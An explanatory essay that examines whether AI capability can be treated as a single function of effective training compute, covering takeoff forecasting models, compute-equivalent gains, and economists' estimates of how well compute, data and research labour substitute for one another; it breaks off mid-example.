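# Whether AI capability is a single-valued function of effective training compute

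## What effective compute is, and the three claims behind a single capability curve

Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, multiplied by a factor for how good the algorithms and data were compared with those of a reference year. Forecasters like it because it lets them reduce a complicated subject to a single curve, with effective compute on the horizontal axis and AI capability on the vertical axis. Capability is often expressed as the share of human cognitive work that AI could take over. Once forecasters have the curve, they only need to predict how fast developers will increase effective compute to predict AI progress.

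The graph only works if capability is a single-valued function of effective compute, meaning that any two models with the same effective compute can do the same things, regardless of the mixture of chips, algorithms and data used to reach it. Researchers disagree about whether this is true, and they tend to misunderstand each other because the curve depends on several claims that can be true or false separately.

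### What developers spend compute on

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that chips perform to train a model. In this notation, 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, puts one Nvidia H100 chip at about 3e22 FLOP a year, so a training run of 1e25 FLOP would occupy more than 300 H100s for a year.

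Compute became forecasters' preferred variable because of scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's errors to its size and to the compute and data used to train it. They most directly predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text. Predicting the share of office work a model could do takes a further step, and most of the debate is about that step.

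A modern model gets its abilities in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. RL needs environments, which are tasks set up so that each attempt can be scored automatically. Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model, including any reasoning it does before it answers.

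*GATE* combines all of this into one quantity. It adds up training compute from every stage, on the grounds that the phases of modern training blend into one another. It then converts inference compute into training compute, at a rate where 10 to 100 times more inference improves ability about as much as 10 times more training. At the less favourable end of that range, a 1e30 FLOP model running with 100 times the inference compute counts as a 1e31 FLOP model. Beyond a few orders of magnitude, no amount of extra inference makes up for too little training.

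### The exchange rate between better methods and more chips

Improvements in algorithms and data also have to be converted into compute, usually by calculating the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) explains the method. Researchers train one model the old way with compute C, and another with the same compute plus the improvement. They then estimate C′, the compute the old way would have needed to reach the second model's higher score. The gain is C′ divided by C.

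Effective compute is E = A × C, where C is training compute and A is the compute-equivalent gain over the reference year's methods. If a new method needs a third of the compute to reach any given score, A is 3, and a run of 1e25 FLOP that uses it counts as 3e25 FLOP of effective compute. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI illustrates the same definition with a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a log scale. The new method's line lies to the left of the old method's, and the horizontal distance between them represents A. One number can describe that distance only if the lines are parallel.

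Gains multiply, so analysts compare them in logarithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a total gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years and attributes a gain of about sevenfold to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's share is about a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

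In current forecasts, A contributes more to the growth of effective compute than C does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has software efficiency growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026 and compute growing 2.6-fold. The product is thirteenfold annual growth in effective compute, with about three-fifths of it, again in logarithms, coming from software. A mistake about how A behaves would therefore affect most of the forecast growth.

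The definition has a known problem with distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. This is a compute multiplier of more than thirty for catching up to a model that already exists. The multiplier for going beyond that model is about one, because the large model has to be trained first and distillation doesn't help a developer surpass it on the same budget.

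A more serious difficulty is that the gain depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not equal a fivefold increase in compute overall, since many improvements are narrow while extra pretraining tends to help broadly. Their survey includes InstructGPT, a method that trains a model first on examples of people following instructions and then to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. Its gain was more than 3,900 on following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but it gave no gain on many others. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics.

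The survey includes no experiments of its own, and many of its figures are lower bounds derived from other papers, so the exact values are unreliable. But the difference between 3,900 and nothing would remain even if the measurement errors were large. A better reply is that a developer applies dozens of such improvements to the same model, and their combined effect may be more even than the effect of any one of them. That could be true, but it is a separate empirical claim that the definition of compute-equivalent gain does not guarantee.

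### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI would go from useful to transformative. Their single axis comes from older work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of the same family, sketches that history. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their predictions on the number of operations per second in the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked instead how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in compute. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added the period when AI can do some jobs but not others, which replaced a single threshold with a curve.

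Davidson assumes that some amount of compute, possibly enormous, would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the ideas of 2020. By AGI he means AI that can readily do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Software progress then only reduces the compute needed, so every form of algorithmic progress acts as a multiplier on physical compute. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. As effective compute rises, AI can automate more tasks, which raises economic output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. This makes effective compute grow faster. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson states the core assumption that capability is "determined by the 'effective compute' used to train it".

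The curve needs two fixed points. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks once a training run reaches 1e32 effective FLOP, measured at 2020 efficiency, and all of them at 1e36. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. The gap between the points is a factor of 10,000. If the curve between them is a straight line on a log scale, each tenfold increase in E adds 20 percentage points, so AI could do 40% of tasks at 1e33 and 60% at 1e34. The length of a takeoff is then the width of that gap on the log scale divided by the speed at which developers cross it.

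The evidence for a 10,000-fold gap is weak, as Davidson says. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and after playing with both, he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it nearly 100,000-fold. Trends at the time suggested that language models would solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger human brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating that to a brain ten times larger, and assuming that a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the training compute, gives a gap of about 100-fold. If some jobs need training on tasks that last weeks rather than seconds, the gap exceeds 100,000-fold. Davidson considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

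The brain-size argument treats intelligence as a single quantity, but Davidson himself notes that AI may suit some tasks far better than others, in which case quite limited systems could automate a good deal of work early on. For the same reason, he puts little weight on a faster, one-dimensional model of takeoff. He thinks his framework best fits an AGI made up of many narrow systems working together, though he still assumes that the tasks AI can do depend on E.

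The framework does not treat data as a separate input. The report lists this as a limitation and suggests that a fuller version might include a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross either with more and better data and environments or with more compute. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson now calls data a crucial input and concludes that shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

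Later models kept the shape but changed the details. *GATE* uses the straight line on a log scale, with a width that users can set. It calls effective compute a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities, meaning that anyone who knows a model's E learns nothing more about its abilities from knowing how its developer reached E. It also acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and leaves out the availability and quality of data.

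METR's note uses an S-shaped curve for the tasks involved in AI research and development:

f = 1 / (1 + (E½ / E)^v)

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can automate, E½ is the effective compute at which it can automate half of them, and v sets the slope of the curve. Going from 50% to 73% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of between about 4.5 and 67, according to the note. METR names the link between effective compute and automation as one of two key uncertainties behind its forecast. That uncertainty is about the slope, but no slope can make the curve accurate if two models with equal E can do different work.

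### Three claims inside one curve

The simplest claim behind the curve, called the constant multiplier, is that A is the same number at every scale. If a method saves two-thirds of the compute in a small training run, it saves two-thirds in a huge one. This claim lets forecasters write E as a plain product.

The one-input claim is that two models with the same E have the same capability profile, meaning the same abilities task by task, regardless of how their developers reached that E. If one developer used an enormous pretraining run and the other used clever RL and good data, nobody could tell which model was which by testing them.

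Finally, many people assume that abilities rise together, so that a single score, such as an average over many benchmarks, describes how good a model is at everything. This is the one-score claim.

The constant multiplier can be false even if the one-input claim is true. In a hypothetical example, model P uses a new method and 1e25 FLOP, and model Q uses the reference method and 1e26 FLOP. In small trials the new method had a compute-equivalent gain of 3, so P should have an effective compute of 3e25 and trail Q. Instead the two models match on every task tried. The gain must have grown from 3 to 10 with scale, so the multiplier is not constant. This is consistent with the one-input claim, since P and Q both have a true E of 1e26 and their profiles match. A forecaster has to replace the number A with a function of C but can keep using the same curve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025)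 make this replacement in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, after experiments in which the transformer's advantage over an older architecture grew with compute.

Now keep the two models and change their test results:

| Model | Programming | Contract review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (new method, 1e25 FLOP) | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Q (reference method, 1e26 FLOP) | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Using the average score still gives a gain of 10 and an E of 1e26 for both models. But if an employer requires a score of at least 60 before giving a task to a model, Q can do both jobs and P only one. The one-input claim therefore fails, which can't be seen from the average alone. P's gain is more than 10 on programming and less than 10 on contracts, much as InstructGPT's gain depended on which benchmark Davidson and colleagues looked at.

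A single automation curve depends on the one-input claim because it assigns each value of E one share of tasks that AI can do, so two models with the same E must be capable of the same amount of work. *GATE* is stricter. It orders all tasks from easy to hard, and effective compute determines how far along that order AI can go. P and Q would reach different points in the order with the same E, which *GATE*'s equations do not allow.

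A single capability curve does not require a constant multiplier, as long as someone knows how A changes with scale. Without that knowledge, forecasters could still draw the curve but would have trouble predicting when developers will reach a given point on it. Abilities also do not have to improve in step. In Davidson's version, AI can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks long before it can do the rest, which is consistent with the framework if E alone determines which tasks AI can do at any point.

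The one-score claim matters because many forecasters use a score to infer where today's models stand on the effective compute axis. The score may combine many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. AI Futures Project instead uses the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, and extrapolates it to estimate how much effective compute AGI would need. If abilities rise together, almost any good test will work for this purpose. If they don't, a forecast based on programming tasks applies only to programming.

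Working backwards also makes the one-input claim look better supported than it is. Suppose an analyst defines a model's E as the compute the old method would have needed to match its score. Two models with equal E then have equal scores by definition, so their agreement is not evidence for the claim. A test of the claim has to compare models that reached the same E in different ways, using tasks that were not used to set E.

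### Three views

On one view, a single number is enough because developers who are short of one ingredient can use more of the others or find ways to produce the missing one. AI Futures Project's model comes close to this in practice, since it implicitly assumes that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress.

Others hold that capability depends on several inputs, including compute, text and RL environments, and that these are poor substitutes for each other. On this view, a developer with ten times the chips but no new data gets much less than ten times the effective compute.

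The remaining view is that each skill depends on its own training data, so model P will stay mediocre at contracts, however well it programs, until somebody trains it on contract work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues against the idea that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation of AI research. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson responds to the worry about data by saying "The market economy will find a way", while Reed doubts that money can overcome the obstacles within months.

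## The case that one number is enough

Forecasters who use effective compute can accept that a developer needs more than chips. Data, algorithms and reasoning time all contribute to capability, and forecasters use compute as the common unit for adding them up, much as prices let us add up the value of things as different as bread and bus tickets.

### Compute as a common currency

Compute can serve as the single number because developers can use it to produce the other inputs. They use it to run experiments that lead to better algorithms, to have existing models write and filter training data, and to let a finished model reason for longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% went into experiments.

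Developers can also move compute to another use when returns fall. METR notes that developers have already scaled up pretraining, RL from human feedback, RL for acting independently, and inference. One or two more such uses could keep progress going.

The argument works only if the exchange rates between inputs, such as compute and data, stay reasonably steady. If each further batch of useful data takes ten times as much compute as the last, a developer can still convert compute into data, but a forecaster can't use today's rate to predict what the next tenfold increase in chips will yield.

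### Why the inputs might grow together

Suppose a developer would gain more from an extra million dollars of data than from an extra million dollars of chips. It should move money from chips to data until both purchases help equally. At that point, an economist can combine the inputs by weighting each one by its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues do this for research effort:

g_R = Σ Sᵢgᵢ

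Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort, gᵢ is the growth rate of each input, and Sᵢ is that input's share of spending. The inputs are human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute used for research. The same reasoning applies to training a model. If a developer spends 60% of its budget on compute and 40% on data, then 10% more compute and 5% more data raise the combined index by about 8%.

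One number can be enough even if the inputs are poor substitutes for one another. A baker can't replace flour with yeast, but a baker who always uses them in the same proportions can predict the number of loaves from the flour alone. Similarly, one number could track AI capability as long as developers kept compute, data and research effort in balance.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They call this the time horizon. In their model, investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress slows if developers add compute more slowly. Because time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute.

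The model rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms and data without more chips, so forecasters can't use it to judge whether such an explosion is possible. More generally, if two quantities have always grown together, their history is little evidence of what would happen if one stopped growing.

The mix can also change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Budget shares from the year before would not have reflected this change in how OpenAI does research, though its training mix may have changed much less. Outsiders can't calculate the index properly because there is no public data on what labs spend on inference for research and very little on what they spend on training data. The argument also assumes that developers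 can buy more of every input at some price, which may not be true of human-written text.

### A usable average

Effective compute could still be a good enough approximation for forecasting. In its December 2025 update, AI Futures Project argues that it is hard to combine many considerations without a quantitative model, and that a model lets others see and change its assumptions. It also thinks compute-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010 was wrong. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and since 2001 Legg has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Neither of those dates has arrived, but both predictions look more plausible today than most others from their time.

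Effective compute can predict a model's average ability accurately even if it predicts ability on individual tasks poorly. Suppose its predictions for each of 100 tasks are typically off by a factor of 10 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the predicted average will typically be off by a factor of only about 1.3. They cancel much less if they have a common cause, such as a developer having good training data for every kind of programming and almost none for legal work.

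Small errors in estimating the share of tasks AI can automate also matter more as that share nears 100%. In METR's model, automating a share f of research tasks makes human researchers 1/(1 − f) times as productive, because people still have to do the rest. They are 100 times as productive at 99% automation, but only 20 times at 95%. A forecaster who expects 99% when AI can do only 95% of the tasks therefore predicts a speedup five times too high.

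METR's model is based on the AI Futures Model but has 8 parameters instead of 33. It still predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in 2032, and METR concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. But both models assume that AI can be placed on a single effective compute axis, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption.

### How the AI Futures Model uses the number

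In the AI Futures Model, effective compute determines what share of coding AI can automate and how good its research taste is, meaning its judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. More automation and better taste speed up research, which raises effective compute further.

The forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In December 2025 they did this by extrapolating time horizons, but the result depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. METR found that changing this one parameter could move the forecast date from 2028 to 2049.

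AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is 2 today and would be about 20 with an Automated Coder. He also estimates that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, so it would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

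All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence for the one-input claim, though. The same people guessed the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three methods also extrapolate over effective compute, so they could all be wrong if it doesn't determine what AI can do.

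The update also changed the model's default display from effective compute to the Epoch index. The forecasters explain that effective compute needs a capability metric to define it, and that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". But they calculate the index directly from effective compute:

ECI = a + b log E

The values of a and b are chosen to match the index's current value of 161 and its current growth of 15 points a year. The new display has a different scale, but the model still represents capability as one number.

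The forecasters adjust by hand for some of what this leaves out. Eli Lifland guesses that including data as a separate input would push the dates back a bit. Brendan Halstead thinks it plausible that AI's alignment and how well it reasons about what is true will become a bottleneck that more technical skill might not overcome.

### Writing capability as C(A × T)

Cunningham and colleagues state the assumption as an equation. They write capability as C(A × T), where A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and C now means capability. Since A and T appear only as a product, doubling either one has exactly the same effect. The authors express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%, so the equation implies:

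ε(C,A) = ε(C,T)

This is convenient because researchers can estimate the effect of compute from scaling studies, while they usually can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. The authors use the equality to investigate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. Their condition is:

return to research × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. The paper sets it to 1 because it estimates that both triple every year. ε(R,C) measures how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the paper has almost no direct evidence about it. ε(C,A) measures the effect of better algorithms on capability, for which the paper substitutes the measured effect of more compute. That effect is 6.5, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index.

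For progress to keep accelerating, each index point would have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from using Claude, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, which the authors think is probably still too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating in this self-sustaining way, although the effect of each point seems to be growing.

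This conclusion assumes that equal proportional increases in algorithmic efficiency and compute raise capability equally. If the increase in efficiency raised capability only half as much, the threshold would be about 31% instead of 15%.

The authors give this qualification themselves. The equality requires a constant multiplier, and they cite Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against one for pretraining. In an appendix they call the plain product C = A × T misspecified and offer an extreme alternative:

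C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both start at 100, so that C is 10,000. Raising only A to 1,000 has no effect on C, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. Raising only T to 1,000 increases C to 100,000, and raising both increases it to a million. If C were simply A times T, raising either one alone would have given 100,000.

The paper also includes a version of the model in which data is a separate input, and another that distinguishes the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. The paper uses C(A × T) as a simplification for a rough calculation and doesn't defend it as a full account of capability.

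### The argument from definition

Forecasters define effective compute by what the old methods would have needed, so AI can't improve without effective compute rising.

Reading ages work the same way. A child has a reading age of 12 if they read as well as an average 12-year-old, so reading age matches reading ability by definition. It would be more informative if it also predicted how well the child does arithmetic. Likewise, if programming tests give one value of effective compute and legal tests another, the definition still holds but is little help to a forecaster, who needs a separate number for each.

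Forecasters also need to know the conversion rate before the new model exists. Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual way of estimating A to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Such a remainder includes anything not measured separately, such as better data and errors in the compute estimates. Because it is calculated afterwards, it describes past progress, and a forecast has to assume that the trend will continue.

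The size of that trend is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects estimates of software progress in pretraining that range, with their error bars, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. For all of training, its author's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Over three years, growth at the two ends of that interval would give gains of 8-fold and 125,000-fold. These differ by a factor of about 16,000, which is larger than Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between 20% and full automation.

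Defenders can reply that effective compute is a unit of measurement, and that their real claim is that progress measured in this unit is regular. Some evidence supports this. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on the Epoch index have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. Several different methods also yield estimates of several-fold software progress a year, and Epoch AI doubts this is a coincidence. The definition of effective compute didn't guarantee either result. However, both mostly concern average scores or broad benchmarks, so they offer much less support for a forecast about a particular job.

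### When no amount of old compute would be enough

The definition fails if the old method's scores level off. If the old method can never score above 60, however much compute it uses, and a new model scores 80, the new model's effective compute is infinite or undefined. Missing information can cause the same problem. A model trained only on text from before 2020 can't reliably name the winner of a 2024 election, no matter how much compute its developer used.

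Davidson avoids this problem by assuming that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI in 2020. This assumption is more generous to the old methods than it sounds, because his Open Philanthropy report gives experts two to five years to experiment with the extra compute and design a training run. They could presumably use some of that time to find better methods. That makes it unclear what counts as a 2020 method, and nobody can run the experiment to find out how much compute it would need.

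Another reply is to change the unit. Suppose that, with a new kind of AI, each doubling of compute brings as much improvement as a 1,000-fold increase did before. Four doublings, or 16 times the compute, would count as a trillionfold increase in the old unit. Forecasters could get manageable numbers by measuring effective compute relative to the new method, much as statisticians update the base year of a price index. They would need a new automation curve, because a tenfold increase in effective compute would no longer bring the same improvement. They couldn't fit that curve until the new method had produced some results.

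## The case that capability has several inputs that replace each other poorly

Economists use production functions to describe how a factory turns inputs such as labour and machines into output. The same functions can describe how a developer turns compute, text and RL environments into capability. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) argues that data should be a separate input in production functions instead of being counted as part of capital, labour or technology. Once the inputs are separate, we can ask how much of one would make up for a shortage of another.

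### One formula for good and bad substitutes

Two inputs are enough to show how this works. Let E be effective compute, with its multiplier now covering only algorithms, and let D be training data, including RL environments. A common production function for capability, Y, is:

Y = (aE^ρ + (1 − a)D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to data. The exponent ρ determines how well the inputs replace each other, which economists usually report as the elasticity of substitution:

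σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If the price of data rises by 1% relative to compute, a developer that wants the same capability at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to data by σ%. Because σ is the same for every mix of inputs, economists call this the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

When ρ is 1, σ is infinite and Y is a weighted sum, so the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes E^a × D^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and Y becomes the smaller of E and D. The developer then needs the inputs in fixed proportions, and any excess of one is useless.

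Suppose a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so Y also starts at 1:

| Case | σ | Y if only E grows 100-fold | Highest possible Y with D fixed | Y if both grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 50.5 | no limit | 100 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 10 | no limit | 100 |
| Poor substitutes | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 100 |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

When σ is below 1, a fixed input caps output. With a σ of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in compute raises Y from 1 to 1.82, and any further increase could add at most another 0.18.

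The usual definition of effective compute, which puts better data into the multiplier, corresponds to the Cobb-Douglas case. Y is then the square root of E × D, so doubling the data always raises Y as much as doubling the compute. With a σ of 0.5, this holds only while the inputs are in balance. At E = 100 and D = 1, doubling the data raises Y from 1.98 to 3.92. No amount of extra compute could do this, so the compute-equivalent gain from doubling the data is infinite. It was 2 when the inputs were in balance, and it rose because the developer already had so much compute.

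All four cases predict the same Y when both inputs grow equally, and their predictions differ little when growth is slightly uneven. If compute grew 100-fold and data 50-fold, Y would reach 75 with perfect substitutes, 71 with Cobb-Douglas and 67 with a σ of 0.5. Nobody measures capability or past inputs precisely enough to distinguish these results. But if compute then grew another 100-fold while data stayed the same, the three formulas would predict 5,025, 707 and 99.5.

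Better algorithms might prevent a shortage of data. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier arguments that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it helps models learn more from the same data. In the formula, this progress multiplies D, so a fixed stock of text need not limit capability even if σ is low. Forecasters would still need two multipliers, one for compute and one for data.

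### When several inputs still make one number

Even if developers let their inputs get out of balance, poor substitution doesn't by itself rule out summarizing capability with a single number. If every task depended on compute and data through the same formula, the formula's output, Y, would be that number. Two models with the same Y would have the same capability profile, even if the inputs worked only in fixed proportions. Forecasters would have to predict data as well as compute, but they could still draw one automation curve with Y on the horizontal axis.

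For this to work, the exchange rate between any two inputs must be the same for every task. The exchange rate is the amount of one input that makes up for losing a little of the other. For tasks i and j, the condition is:

(∂Yᵢ/∂E) / (∂Yᵢ/∂D) = (∂Yⱼ/∂E) / (∂Yⱼ/∂D)

Each side is the effect of a little more compute divided by the effect of a little more data. This ratio can change with the mix of inputs as long as it changes in the same way for every task.

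On a graph with compute on one axis and data on the other, the combinations that produce a particular coding score form a curve. If data can replace compute at the same rate for every task, at every point on the graph, then scores on every other task are also constant along each curve, and numbering the curves gives a single index of capability. If the rates differ between tasks, the curves for different tasks cross, so two models can have the same coding score but different scores on another task.

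Suppose that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves coding as much as tripling pretraining compute, but improves factual recall only as much as a 1.1-fold increase in pretraining compute. One developer increases RL compute tenfold, and another triples pretraining compute. Their models code equally well, so an index based on coding would rate them equally. But the second developer's model is better at factual recall, by as much as if it had about 2.7 times the pretraining compute.

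Inputs that are perfect substitutes can also fail this condition. Suppose one more unit of data is worth two units of compute for legal work but half a unit for chemistry. Developers could always make up for missing data with compute, but no single index would rank models correctly in both fields. A low σ means that forecasters can't ignore a scarce input. Substitution rates that differ between fields create a separate problem, because forecasters then can't combine the inputs into one number.

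Different rates cause little error in forecasts while the mix of inputs stays the same, but they make forecasts inaccurate when the mix changes, for example when developers move much of their compute from pretraining to RL.

### Estimates for training inputs

There are few direct estimates of σ for training, and the best known comes from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022. This formula predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of text:

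loss = floor + p/N^α + q/D^β

N is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values in the model, and D is here the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used to train it. The floor is the lowest loss any model could reach, and the other symbols are constants fitted to training runs. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, define quality as 1 divided by the loss above the floor. If α and β are equal, then:

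σ = 1/(1 + α)

The exponents in the original study were 0.34 and 0.28. Hao and Merrill average them, which gives a σ of about 0.76. Applying the same formula to the exponents they list from later studies gives values between 0.74 and 0.83.

With a σ of 0.76, the ceiling is fairly high. In the earlier example, increasing one input 100-fold would raise Y to about 4.7, and increasing it without limit would raise Y to about 9.2. For a language model that starts with the best balance of size and text, making it infinitely large without adding text would help as much as an 85-fold increase in compute spread evenly over both. Hao and Merrill assume fixed proportions to simplify their own economic model, and consider this a reasonable approximation. It is a rough one, because under fixed proportions enlarging the model without adding text would not help at all.

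This σ describes how easily model size can replace text, whereas forecasters want to know how easily compute can. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text (N × D), so adding text also adds compute. A developer with spare chips can also train on the same text several times, which this formula doesn't cover.

The formula also makes σ less than 1 for any positive α, so the experiments could show how strongly the inputs complement each other but could not have found them to be good substitutes. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) does use compute and data as its two inputs, but it has the same problem. It sets σ at about 0.83 based on the shape of scaling laws, without estimating it separately.

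In their own experiments for *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) took a model that could already recognise images and fine-tuned it in 80 settings, varying the number of images, the size of the model and the number of categories it had to tell apart. They also varied the number of training steps, which are rounds of adjustment to the model. Steps are a closer stand-in for compute because a developer can add them without adding images.

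Li and colleagues report that σ between images and training steps falls from 0.98 for tasks with two categories to 0.67 for tasks with 1,000. The 0.67 figure is an extrapolation, since the largest task they tested had 500 categories. Their published parameters seem to imply about 0.88 for the two-category task, but σ still falls as the number of categories grows. They acknowledge that their formula forces σ to lie between 0 and 1. For simple tasks, more images barely reduced errors, because the fitted exponent on data was only 0.02. The high σ for these tasks therefore doesn't mean that extra images were a good replacement for training.

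Li and colleagues also provide evidence against a single exchange rate between training steps and model size that holds across tasks. In their smaller configuration, 1% more steps helped about as much as a 1% larger model on two-category tasks, but nearly twice as much on 500-category tasks. In the larger configuration, which had more of every input, 1% more steps helped about 3 times as much as a 1% larger model on two-category tasks and about 2.5 times as much on 500-category tasks. An index that weighted steps and model size correctly for one kind of task would therefore be wrong for the other, though less so in the larger configuration. These were narrow classifiers fine-tuned for one task at a time, so the differences could be larger or smaller in a general model that learns many tasks together.

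None of these studies includes RL environments. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished. *The Economics of AI Training Data* finds no public data linking firms' training datasets to their models' performance and revenue, so researchers can't fill the gap from company records.

### Researchers and experiments

The best-known estimates of σ in AI are for research, where the output is progress in algorithms and the inputs are researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. These estimates don't show whether compute can replace data in a training run. A lab whose clever researchers need few experiments might still be unable to train a model that does legal work well without legal data.

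Researchers care about this σ because AI could soon supply a huge amount of research labour while the number of chips grows slowly. An earlier paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumes a σ of 1 between scientists and compute in its growth model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate it for AI labs. They describe progress in algorithms as:

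Ȧ = θA^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms and Ȧ is how fast it improves. F is a CES function of research compute K and research labour L. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, λ allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers, so that better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips. If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they think is possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits F, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

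To estimate σ, they assembled 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assume that labs minimise costs, so a lab's ratio of compute to staff should respond to the ratio of wages to compute prices:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Their estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, since results from a tiny model may be a poor guide to a huge one. This number is research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run, times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean the two inputs have to be used in fixed proportions.

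A hypothetical lab shows how the same history can give both answers. It spends $1 million each on researchers and compute. Over the next few years, wages and staff numbers stay the same, but compute becomes 10 times cheaper and frontier training runs grow 100-fold, so the lab now spends $10 million on compute.

- The lab has 100 times as much compute as before, after a tenfold fall in its price. It seems to have switched eagerly to the cheaper input, which implies a σ of 2.
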